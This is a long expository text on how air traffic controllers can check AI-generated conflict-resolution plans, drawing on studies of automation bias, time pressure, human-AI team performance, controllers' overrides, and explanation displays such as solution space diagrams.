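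### Is it faster to check a plan than to make one?

If an AI-generated plan fails the check, the controller still has to devise another with less time left, so checking can be slower than devising a plan from the start. Checking often looks faster because the hard part, finding a solution, is already done.

Suppose a controller needs 40 seconds to devise a solution and 25 seconds to check one proposed by software, and that four in five of the software's plans are acceptable. Checking the software's plan first takes 33 seconds on average (25, plus 40 in one case out of five), which saves 7 seconds. With these figures, the software saves time if more than five in eight of its plans are acceptable.

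A controller facing a deadline needs to allow for the bad case, not the average. Rejecting the software's plan and starting again takes 65 seconds. If the turn in the head-on example arrives after 90 seconds, the controller has 43 seconds left, which is more than enough to check the plan and just enough to devise a solution from scratch, but not enough to do both. The controller should therefore decide what to do if the plan fails before starting to check it.

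People may check less when time is short. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 point, a correct but inferior one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so always accepting its recommendation would have scored 0.70 on average. The AI also gave a short reason, which participants could check against the rules.

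One group got no advice, a second saw the advice together with the puzzle, and a third had to answer first and could revise after seeing the advice. A fourth group received a random mix of all three. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with two. One timer counted down the session, and the other showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which participants could exceed. The table leaves out the mixed group.

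| Condition | Average score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Same answer as flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Under the timer, people without advice became much less accurate, while the accuracy of people with advice fell by only 0.03 points, so advice helped more when time was short. But participants who saw the advice immediately also followed wrong or inferior advice much more often. Answering before seeing the advice reduced this tendency but added 14 seconds per puzzle.

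The last column somewhat overstates how much people deferred to the AI, because some would have chosen the same worse medicine without its help. This overstatement cannot easily explain the rise from 41% to 59%, since the puzzles were the same kind with and without the timer.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers made no significant difference to how often people followed flawed advice shown with the puzzle. Participants who had worked with a timer kept hurrying in the blocks without one, so the researchers gave each person only one condition in the main experiment. The study did not test controllers, but if they behave the same way, they could carry a habit of quick acceptance from the morning rush into a quiet afternoon.

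Time pressure can also make people rely less on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which all participants answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to revise their answers usually made them rely on the advice less. Perhaps people in a hurry use whichever answer they have first, so they keep their own if they have formed one and otherwise accept the AI's.

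Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice immediately gave the better balance of speed and accuracy under pressure. This conclusion holds for a series of puzzles, where immediate advice produced more points per minute than having participants answer first. It does not follow for air traffic control, where one bad decision can outweigh any number of good ones. Unlike in a control room, the participants were not experts, all the information was on the screen, and the puzzles did not get harder while participants thought about them. A working tool would also have to be right far more than 60% of the time, and people might check it less as a result.

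Still, the result suggests matching the design to the time available. A controller with two minutes has time to form a rough solution before looking at the software's, but with 30 seconds left, that step could take about half the time.

Evidence from working controllers is much more limited. Gaube and colleagues, 20 researchers from several disciplines, wrote in March 2026 that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI are "yet to be understood".

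### Six questions, in order

The check below combines several sources and is not an official procedure. Much of it draws on Gaube and colleagues, who give an expert description of how oversight should work. They include air traffic control among their worked examples but did not study controllers. The questions that can rule out a plan immediately come first.

1. Are the data current? Gaube and colleagues list incorrect input among the ways the software can fail, and they describe controllers comparing its output with flight strips, the records of what each aircraft has been cleared to do. The controller should check that the plan starts from the clearances now in force and see how old it is. In the head-on example, a plan computed 40 seconds ago assumes that the aircraft are 10 miles further apart than they are.

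2. Does the plan ensure separation? This is the standard that NATS teaches its trainees, according to Carvell and colleagues. The 1,000-foot climb meets it if the new level is free, because the aircraft can stay there indefinitely. The turn keeps this pair apart but sends one of them away from its route, so somebody will have to turn it back before it meets other traffic or leaves the sector.

3. What else does it affect? Gaube and colleagues warn that software can solve one conflict and create another, or may lack information that the controller has. The controller looks along the new path and level for a third aircraft, then at the agreed exit conditions. Colleagues matter here too, since a planning controller may already have arranged something with the next sector on the basis of the old route.

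4. Can the pilot comply? *Speed and Timeliness of Communication*, an article on radio procedure, points out that a crew may be unable to meet a restriction or may need to leave its heading or level to avoid weather. It adds that pilots are busiest during take-off, initial climb, approach and landing, and when something has gone wrong on board. If the plan turns an aircraft towards a thunderstorm, the pilot may refuse, and the controller will have spent part of the remaining time on the exchange.

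5. What if the pilot misses the instruction or acts on it late? The slow responses in the Swedish data are one reason to ask. The Air France flight at Maastricht is another, because nearly four minutes after the controller had told the pilot to continue on the same heading, the pilot asked for confirmation. In the head-on example, a controller who orders the turn after 40 seconds has another 93 seconds in which to notice a missed call and repeat it. One who orders it after 130 seconds has 3.

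6. Can it be reversed? None of these sources makes this a separate test, but it follows from the limits of the other five, any of which may miss something. Wüstenbecker and colleagues quote earlier measurements in which pilots completed heading changes in 69 seconds on average and altitude changes in 176. A mistaken turn is therefore usually quicker to undo than a large change of level, although a climb of only 1,000 feet is quick too.

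A controller with two minutes can go through all six questions, but one with only 15 seconds has to start with the first two. A doubtful answer to either is then a reason to choose a simpler plan.

Gaube and colleagues list accepting, changing and overriding a recommendation as possible responses, along with asking somebody else, such as the pilot or a supervisor. Asking the pilot "can you accept a higher level?" settles the fourth question in a few seconds, and if the answer is no, the controller still has time to try a descent.

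### Comparing the options

If several plans pass the check, or none passes it fully, the controller has to compare them. The most important considerations are each plan's worst credible outcome, how easily the plan can be undone, and the consequences of waiting.

A credible outcome is one that happens often enough for a controller to plan for it. Examples are a pilot taking 90 seconds to respond, a missed call and a poor rate of climb. If the controller had to allow for every imaginable failure, no plan would be acceptable.

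Suppose the software proposes the 30-degree turn 40 seconds after the conflict appears. The controller can order the turn, order a climb instead, or spend another minute looking for something better. The table shows what happens if the pilot begins the manoeuvre after 30 seconds, as assumed, or after 90.

| Option | Response after 30 s | Response after 90 s |
|---|---|---|
| Turn now | They miss by 11 miles | They miss by 7.1 miles |
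| Climb now | Aircraft 1,000 feet higher with 110 s to spare | Aircraft 1,000 feet higher with 50 s to spare |
| Wait 60 s, then turn | They miss by 7.1 miles | They miss by 3.2 miles, and separation is lost |
| Wait 60 s, then climb | Aircraft 1,000 feet higher with 50 s to spare | Climb finishes 10 s too late, and separation is lost |

The right-hand column shows the risk of waiting, which the middle column does not, because every option there keeps the aircraft apart. A minute the controller spends thinking uses the same reserve as a minute's delay in the pilot's reaction, and the reserve in this example covers only one of them.

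Acting early also has a downside. If the aircraft flies the 30-degree heading for two minutes and takes two more to return to its route, it covers about 4 extra miles, which adds about half a minute of flying. Even if the conflict turns out to be a false alarm, this delay is minor compared with a loss of separation.

The better argument for waiting is that the plan itself may be dangerous. More analysis is justified when it could reveal something worse than the delay would cause. If the controller has not yet looked for traffic on the new heading, the worst credible outcome of turning now is a second conflict, with a third aircraft. It is worth spending another ten seconds to look there, but not another minute to look for a route that saves 2 miles.

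This balance changes as the conflict gets closer. When it is still 15 minutes away, a minute's delay does almost no harm. A planning controller can reasonably wait, because the forecast may improve and the conflict may disappear without any action. With three minutes left, a tactical controller who waits is losing options for resolving it.

It is sensible for a controller comparing options to first reject any whose worst credible outcome is a loss of separation with no time for a second attempt. Among the rest, a controller who is unsure of the data should prefer the option that is easiest to undo. The controller should consider distance and fuel last. A controller who overrides a plan that software ranked by a weighted score may be applying a different order of priorities to the same facts.

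### When to act first and analyse later

Sometimes the best choice is a simple clearance that is safe by itself and gives the controller time to think, such as stopping a climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic.

In the head-on case, the controller cannot gain time by doing nothing, because the existing clearances lead to the conflict. Gaube and colleagues note that controllers cannot pause an aircraft, whereas a signaller can often keep a train at a red signal while working out what to do. The nearest equivalent here is to move one aircraft up or down by 1,000 feet. Once it has reached a free level, the controller can take as long as necessary to plan the next step. The turn gives the controller less time because the aircraft keeps moving away from its route.

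A holding action is better than further analysis when it ensures separation without another instruction, its drawbacks are small, and the analysis is unlikely to finish in time. The last condition is easier to judge if the controller sets a time limit in advance. In the example, the controller must issue the turn by 133 seconds or the climb by 150. The controller can therefore examine the proposed turn until 133 seconds and, if still unsure, order the climb 17 seconds before its deadline. This works only if the controller has already checked that the higher level is free and the aircraft can climb to it. Otherwise, the controller must also make those checks within the 17 seconds.

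Holding actions create extra work, which becomes a problem when controllers use them too often. An aircraft stopped below its planned level still has to climb, so the controller has to check for conflicts again and issue at least one more clearance. With ten such aircraft, the controller has ten unfinished jobs and less time to judge the next plan.

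## When a human check improves the plan, and when it makes it worse

A controller who checks an AI plan can go wrong by accepting a bad plan, or by rejecting a good one and replacing it with a worse one. Arguments for human oversight usually concern the bad plans. But if the software is mostly right, controllers see far more good plans than bad ones, and even a slight tendency to reject good plans can cancel the benefit of catching bad ones.

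### Counting what a check catches and what it spoils

Signal detection theory sorts yes-or-no judgements by whether a signal was present and whether the observer reported it. Here the observer is the controller, and the signal is a bad plan, meaning one that an expert with all the facts and plenty of time would reject.

| | The plan is bad | The plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| Controller refuses it | Hit | False override |
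| Controller accepts it | Miss | Correct acceptance |

Let *p* be the share of plans that are bad, *d* the share of bad plans that the controller catches, and *f* the share of good plans that the controller wrongly overrides. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × (loss avoided by catching a bad plan) > (1 − *p*) × *f* × (loss added by replacing a good plan) + cost of delay

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of plans are bad, and that the controller catches 60% of those and overrides 5% of the good ones. In 100 plans, the controller catches 1.2 bad plans and overrides 4.9 good ones, so only about one in five refusals stops a bad plan. The check improves outcomes only if overriding a good plan does less than about a quarter as much harm as missing a bad one, and any delay from checking lowers that threshold.

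Replacing a good plan often does little harm. If the controller's own solution is also safe but 3 miles longer, the loss is some fuel, and the check is still easily worthwhile. The check becomes risky when the replacement may itself be bad. If a share *q* of the controller's replacements are bad, the check removes 1.2 × (1 − *q*) bad plans per hundred and introduces 4.9 × *q* new ones, so it breaks even when *q* is about 20%. A controller with several minutes left will surely keep *q* below that, but one who has used most of the time on the check and has 20 seconds left might not.

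Better software makes the condition harder to meet, because there are fewer bad plans to catch and slightly more good ones to spoil:

| Share of plans that are bad | Bad plans caught per 100 | Good plans overridden per 100 | Check pays if spoiling a good plan costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 times a miss |
| 2% | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1/4 of a miss |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1/17 of a miss |
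| 0.1% | 0.06 | 5.0 | 1/83 of a miss |

The table unrealistically holds the controller's behaviour fixed. People adjust how readily they refuse plans, which raises or lowers *d* and *f* together. In the standard version of the theory, a controller who can tell good plans from bad exactly as well as the one above, but trusts the software more, might override only 1% of good plans and catch 33% of bad ones. A more suspicious controller with the same ability might override 15% of good plans and catch 81% of bad ones.

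Which controller does best depends on how much more harmful it is to miss a bad plan than to spoil a good one. If missing a bad plan is 50 times as harmful, the suspicious controller does best. If it is only 5 times as harmful, the trusting one does best, and the suspicious one does more harm than no check at all.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Part of it is a greater readiness to accept recommendations, which a supervisor could in principle correct by asking controllers to be more suspicious. But a controller who has stopped looking at the traffic can no longer tell good plans from bad, and asking that controller to refuse more often would mostly lead them to reject good plans.

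Gaube and colleagues list three aims for human oversight, from easiest to hardest: taking over when the software fails, catching its errors, and "synergy", where people and software together do better than either alone. An employer who counts only caught errors measures only *d*. Synergy also requires a low *f*. False overrides are much harder to count than caught errors, because nobody flies the plan the controller refused.

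### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

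On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

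Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier work in which other researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27% of cases in both tasks, so *p* was the same. For every 100 hotel reviews, people spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more per 100 than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that people who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine.

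The kind of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and an apparent gain when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, not clearly different from zero). Accepting or refusing an advisory is a choice among fixed options. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a controller would with an advisory. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but three experiments are far too few to support a conclusion.

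These averages poorly predict what would happen in any particular control room. Results varied enormously between experiments, and almost none of that variation was due to chance. Many participants were students or people recruited online, though some were doctors. A plain accuracy score also treats all errors as equal, whereas a controller can accept many detours to avoid one loss of separation. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination of human and AI, because the baseline is whichever of the two scored higher alone, and that score may partly reflect luck.

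Whether the person or the software is better at the task is a more useful guide to whether a human check will help. For now it favours the controller, since the software agents that took NATS's trainee examination in 2025 did not pass it. But AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023. If the same pattern holds, a routine human check is likely to make the result worse on any task where software overtakes people.

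### The dispute over expert judgement

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how far to trust experts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) traces the sceptical side to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical formulas, on outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the clinicians' information. In a later review of 136 such comparisons by Grove and others, the formula was better in 63, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

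Much of the formulas' advantage is consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test results, and built a formula to imitate how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the formula almost always beat the clinician it imitated. It used no knowledge the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer to the same case.

Klein's side of the argument rests on studies of experts at work, such as the firefighters on whom he based his model of rapid decisions. Another example is a group of nurses who could detect a dangerous infection in newborn babies before the blood test came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and found a set of warning signs. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, so a formula based on the textbooks of the day would have missed them.

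Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, expected to disagree with Klein about most of this, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation has to offer reliable cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor sign that the intuition is right.

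Routine air traffic meets both conditions, at least for keeping aircraft apart. Aircraft obey the laws of physics and mostly follow procedures, and controllers see the results of their clearances within minutes, many times a shift.

Judging a machine's plans is a different job with worse feedback. A controller who refuses a good plan sees the replacement work and may conclude that the refusal was right. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who predicted typhoid after feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting them. An override is far less harmful, but it also prevents the controller from finding out whether the refused plan would have worked.

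Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Twenty years of separating aircraft does not by itself make a controller a good judge of software. Controllers don't see how the plans they refuse would have turned out, but instructors could supply some of that feedback by replaying those plans in a simulator.

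Kahneman and Klein also expect algorithms to outperform people where cues are very reliable, as in automatic transport at airports, because people's attention sometimes lapses. A human check may therefore add least when traffic is simple and the data are good, which supports Maastricht's choice to automate simple traffic first.

Rare emergencies give controllers too little practice to develop reliable judgement. A controller may never have handled a complete radio failure in busy traffic, and simulator sessions only partly make up for that. But the case for relying on software is also weak in such emergencies. A good algorithm needs a complete list of the relevant variables, a reliable measure of success, many similar past cases and stable conditions, and an emergency can remove any of these. An experienced controller may still notice that the situation fits no familiar pattern, an ability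 that Klein in particular counts as a mark of real expertise. Noticing this doesn't provide a solution, but it is a good reason to stop trusting the plan and issue a simple clearance that is safe by itself.

### Imperfect conflict aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which pilots and controllers share the decisions. An aid warned the controllers of conflicts but left them to find the solutions. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

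Automation bias can lead people to follow a tool's wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss something the tool leaves out (an error of omission). Errors of omission are harder to guard against because the screen shows nothing to question.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to future air traffic management*, also studied certified controllers using an imperfect conflict aid. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a review for the FAA, converted the results into effect sizes on a scale close to Hedges' *g*. The aid gave practically no benefit (0.07) when it raised no false alarms but missed a third of conflicts, and a moderate improvement (0.49) when it caught every conflict but a quarter of its alerts were false.

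Controllers may cope better with false alarms than with missed conflicts. This is plausible because they can check an alert against the radar in seconds, but to guard against misses they have to keep searching the whole sector. However, the aid with the false alarms was also right more often overall, 75% of the time against 67%, which could also explain the result.

Rein and colleagues also estimated how accurate an aid must be to help rather than hinder. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the threshold was 65%, close to the 70% that Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007. Both estimates are uncertain. The newer one has a confidence interval from 39% to 72%, only one of the 12 studies used certified controllers, and both studies in which an aid made things worse came from the same research group.

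Percentage correct also depends on which cases are counted. Controllers generally thought that the FAA's conflict probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead, gave too many false or nuisance alerts. Engineers tested it on pairs of aircraft that passed fairly close, in one set of tests within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet. Its score was above the whole confidence interval when Rein and colleagues counted every harmless pair that the probe had rightly ignored, and below it when they counted none of them. The same problem affects any measurement of *p* for an AI planner, because a planner that proposes hundreds of trivial clearances will have a low share of bad plans however badly it handles the difficult ones.

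A tool with many false alarms can still be useful. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes work published in 2009 by Christopher Wickens and others on a conflict-detection aid with a 45% false-alarm rate. The false alarms had little effect on how controllers used the aid, and safety did not suffer because controllers anticipated conflicts and checked the alerts against the raw data. This may not extend to AI plans. A glance at the radar can show whether two aircraft are converging, but checking a coordinated plan for four aircraft takes much longer, and controllers who find that most of this effort is wasted may stop checking.

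### Controllers who refused their own solutions

Westin was mainly interested in strategic conformance, the match between a machine's way of solving a problem and the operator's. Earlier projects had tried to build software that solved conflicts as controllers do, but could not guarantee a match. Westin, with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, guaranteed it by replaying controllers' own solutions instead of computing new ones.

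Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, including three trainees near the end of their training and one tower controller. In the first week they solved conflicts unaided, in two-minute scenarios that ran at four times normal speed. All the aircraft flew at one level, so the controllers could only turn them or change their speed. In the fourth week they saw the same conflicts again, with the picture rotated and the waypoints renamed, and received advisories that supposedly came from an automated tool. Half of these replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers had 15 seconds to respond, and later said they had not recognised their own solutions.

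| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |

Conformance made controllers quicker and more willing to accept. But they still refused their own solutions a quarter of the time, 64 out of 256. (Sixteen controllers with sixteen runs each would give only half as many advisories as Westin counts, so the percentages may be more dependable than the totals.)

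Prejudice against machines is one possible explanation, and Westin tested it with five Swedish approach controllers. The display labelled each advisory as coming from either a human controller or automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so the label made no apparent difference. In a questionnaire, they slightly favoured the human adviser and thought its solutions were more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. The test cannot rule out prejudice, because it had only five participants and they accepted nearly every advisory. Two of them said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with.

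Inconsistency is a better-supported explanation. Westin compared controllers' unaided solutions to repeated conflicts and found that the controllers mostly kept to the same general approach, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction of the turn and the exact heading. Goldberg's clinicians were also inconsistent. Some controllers may also have learned a better solution between the first week and the fourth.

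Controllers in the Shannon experiment refused 34% of the advisories, although every advisory solved the conflict and the controllers had been told so. The instructions had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred, so these refusals probably reflect taste more than doubt about safety. If controllers overrode 34% of good plans in the illustration above, they would replace about 33 good plans for every 1.2 bad ones they caught. The share of bad replacements at which the check breaks even would then fall from 20% to 3.5%.

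Controllers also accepted more advisories in heavy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%). Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate the advisories under pressure, which fits the puzzle experiment in which timers made people follow flawed advice more often. Software errors may have the opposite effect. According to research that Westin reviews, people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, and their trust takes time to recover, so one bad plan could lead to a series of false overrides.

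Conformance looks attractive to designers and is an argument for software like Hawk that uses standard manoeuvres, but it raises acceptance without improving the plan. Westin warns that personalised systems can win trust regardless of how well they perform. All the advisories were safe, so the experiments could not show whether controllers would also accept a bad plan more readily if it resembled their own. The faster responses suggest that they might, in which case conformance would lower both *d* and *f*. MAHALO, a later European project, tried conformance with machine-learning advisories, together with explanations of the kind the next section covers.

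### When refusing is reasonable

In many experiments, everything relevant is on the participant's screen, so refusing a correct recommendation is a mistake. But controllers often have information that the software lacks. A pilot may have just misheard two instructions in a row, or the next sector may have agreed by telephone to take an aircraft at a different level. In these cases the software doesn't meet the requirement for a complete list of variables, and its consistency can't make up for that.

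Such information changes *p* for that plan. Suppose again that 2% of plans are bad. If a particular warning sign accompanies half of the bad plans but only 1% of the good ones, a plan with that sign has about a 50% chance of being bad, and refusing it is sensible. A vague feeling that the plan looks odd might also accompany half of the bad plans, but if it accompanies a quarter of the good ones, such a plan has only about a 4% chance of being bad. An unfamiliar solution from an optimiser like Falcon will often produce that feeling. The feeling justifies another look if there is time, but it is weak grounds for an override.

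The same reasoning applies to choosing which plans a person should check. Suppose software could flag the 10% of plans made with old data or in unusual traffic, and these included four-fifths of the bad plans. A controller who checked only the flagged plans, still catching 60% of the bad ones and spoiling 5% of the good ones, would catch 0.96 bad plans and spoil 0.42 good ones for every hundred plans produced. This would catch four-fifths as many bad plans as checking everything and spoil less than a tenth as many good ones, while leaving far more time for each check. However, controllers who rarely see the easy plans might not stay ready for the hard ones.

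Flagging also misses problems that don't appear in the software's data. The software can flag a plan because its wind data are old, but not because of a telephone call that nobody entered. Controllers would still need to be able to see unflagged plans and stop one when they have information that the software lacks.

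## Displays and explanations that help an operator check a plan

Controllers can catch a bad plan only if something on the screen, or something they already know, reveals the fault, and a display that reveals one kind of fault can easily hide another.

In the earlier example, an aircraft descends from 36,000 feet to 30,000 through the level of crossing traffic at 33,000. It has to lose 4,000 feet in four minutes to be 1,000 feet below that traffic in time. The software's predicted descent rate is 1,500 feet per minute, but the plan works at any rate of at least 1,000, or 1,333 if the pilot starts a minute late. The controller needs to find out these minimum rates, and the table shows how much six kinds of display would help. The reading times are rough estimates, not measurements.

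| Display | What appears | Error it could expose | Time to read | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | "Descend to 30,000 feet" | An obvious mistake, such as the wrong aircraft | 1–2 s | It looks the same with or without a margin |
| Action and reason | "Passes 3,000 feet below crossing traffic" | A false premise, such as an old clearance | 3–5 s | A true reason can omit the condition it depends on |
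| Uncertainty | A band of heights the aircraft may have reached | No margin for error | 3–5 s per aircraft | The band covers only the errors in the model |
| Set of safe actions | Every level or heading, with the unsafe ones marked | A new conflict, or a poor choice among safe options | 5–10 s | Unmarked options look equally good |
| Criticism | Nothing, until the controller enters a faulty plan | A mistake in the controller's own plan | None while it stays silent | Silence looks like approval |
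| Evidence for and against | Points on each side for several clearances | A neglected side effect or a wrong goal | 15 s or more | The choice of evidence favours one option |

### Reasons and uncertainty

An explanation helps most when it states what would make the plan fail. "Safe at 1,000 feet per minute or more" gives the controller a rate to check against the radar a minute later. The label "conflict-free" doesn't allow such a check, and neither does an accurate account of how the algorithm works. Kent and colleagues describe rules-based systems as transparent but say these systems rarely check safety under uncertainty. A controller could follow every step of such a program's reasoning and find nothing wrong, because the program's fault is that it leaves out this check.

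An uncertainty display would show the missing margin. A band that allows for the average error of Project Bluebird's improved model, 566 feet per minute, puts the aircraft between 30,000 and about 32,300 feet after four minutes, and the upper edge is too close to the crossing traffic. Even this band is too narrow, because if the errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, about one aircraft in five will descend more slowly than it allows. A band wide enough for 95% of flights would extend past the other aircraft's level to nearly 35,600 feet. With errors distributed this way, the chance of losing separation would be about one in six.

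Few controllers would accept the descent after seeing that. But in a busy sector wide bands would overlap everywhere, and controllers might refuse good plans or learn to ignore the bands. A band calculated only from descent rates also leaves out pilots who respond late and clearances that are misheard. Maastricht's planned software deals with part of the problem before it displays anything, by using a growing separation margin. This gives the controller nothing extra to read, but the controller can't see how much of the margin is left.

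### Showing the whole set of safe actions

In ecological interface design, designers draw the physical limits of a task on the screen so that operators can reason with them directly. One example, for conflicts between aircraft, is the solution space diagram. It is a circle around a selected aircraft, in which direction stands for heading and distance from the centre stands for speed. Rings mark the range of speeds the aircraft can fly. Red zones mark the combinations of heading and speed that would bring it too close to another aircraft.

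In the earlier head-on example, with the aircraft 60 miles apart at equal speeds, the red zone covers headings up to about 10 degrees either side of the present one. At 30 miles it covers 19 degrees each way, and at 20 miles 29 degrees. The controller can see on the diagram that fewer safe headings remain as the aircraft get closer. If the software proposes a 20-degree turn at 30 miles, the new heading lies just outside the red zone, and the aircraft will pass only 5.2 miles apart. A third aircraft adds a second red zone, so the controller can easily spot a turn that solves one conflict but creates another.

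The diagram also has limits. This version covers only the horizontal plane, so it would be no help with the descending aircraft. If it projects the other aircraft's path straight ahead, it will be wrong as soon as that aircraft turns at a waypoint. A mismatch between the diagram and an advisory can still be informative. Suppose the software uses the route that an aircraft transmits, while the diagram uses only its present track on radar. If an advisory points into a red zone, the controller has something specific to check, because either one of the two is wrong or the transmitted route includes a turn that the diagram does not show.

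### Criticising a plan instead of proposing one

A critiquing tool checks a plan the controller has already made and responds only if it finds a fault. The what-if function in iFACTS works in much the same way. Controllers don't have to reconstruct the reasoning behind a plan they didn't make, but they need time to devise their own. If that takes 40 seconds, as in the earlier illustration, a controller with only 30 seconds left cannot use the tool.

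A critic also needs information about what the controller intends, but controllers do not enter every intention into a computer. Johannes Kepler University Linz's *AWARE* describes a European project, running from June 2024 to November 2026, that aims to have software anticipate controllers' needs by inferring their intent and goals. If a critic infers the wrong intent, it will flag problems in a plan the controller does not have.

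In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the software gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering, without recommending one. For the descending aircraft, the evidence for 30,000 feet would be lower fuel use and an early arrival at the exit level, and the evidence against it would be the required descent rate. For 34,000 feet, the software could show that the clearance stays safe without another instruction, but that the aircraft may miss its exit level. The controller can then see a trade-off that would otherwise be hidden in an objective function.

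A planning controller with 15 minutes could make good use of this list, but a tactical controller with 33 seconds probably could not, because each extra option adds more to read. The list can also leave out information that nobody has entered into the computer.

### Liking a display and catching errors with it

Researchers often judge an explanation by whether people accept the advice, trust it or say they understand it. None of these shows whether the explanation helps people catch a bad plan, and higher acceptance can mean that people are accepting more bad plans.

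In the earlier illustration, 2% of plans are bad, and controllers catch 60% of those and override 5% of the good ones, so they accept 93.9% of all plans. Suppose display X makes the software look more convincing, so controllers override only 3% of good plans but catch only 40% of bad ones. The acceptance rate rises to 96.3%. Suppose display Y instead helps controllers catch 80% of bad plans, while they still override 5% of good ones. The acceptance rate falls to 93.5%. A designer who judged the displays by acceptance rate would choose X, although it lets through three times as many bad plans as Y.

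Measuring directly how often people catch wrong plans takes many wrong plans. If people catch 60% of them with one display and 80% with another, an experimenter needs about 80 wrong plans per display to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. At a natural rate of 2%, that means 4,000 plans per display. Experimenters therefore have to plant faults, but not so many that participants expect one every few minutes and search harder than they would at work.

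Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, used a solution space diagram to help people diagnose faults in automated advice, a task relevant to checking a plan. Sixteen participants monitored the automation in a simulation. The two larger European trials of explanations tested something else.

### The MAHALO simulations

MAHALO varied both strategic conformance and the amount of explanation. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report on 34 controllers, of whom they analysed 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. (The project's later guidelines give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.)

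Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts without advice. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a software agent that handled the routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. A "personal" advisory imitated that controller's earlier solutions, a "group" advisory imitated the group's, and an "optimised" one ignored both and tried to keep the aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. Each type came with three displays:

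- a line showing the proposed heading;
- the line and a solution space diagram;
- the line, the diagram and a short text that included the separation the advisory aimed for.

Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts, one with the aircraft's paths at 68 degrees to each other and one at 134 degrees. Controllers could accept the advice or change it, either slightly or more substantially. In Sweden they could also reject it.

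The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the measures. If anything, the data leaned towards less favourable responses with more information. The type of advice did matter, but inconsistently:

| Conflict | Usually accepted as given | Often altered | Separation the optimised advice aimed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised | Personal, group | 6.6 miles |
| Italy, 134° | No significant difference | – | 7.7 miles |
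| Sweden, 68° | Personal | Optimised, group | 10.7 miles |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal, group | Optimised | 10.5 miles |

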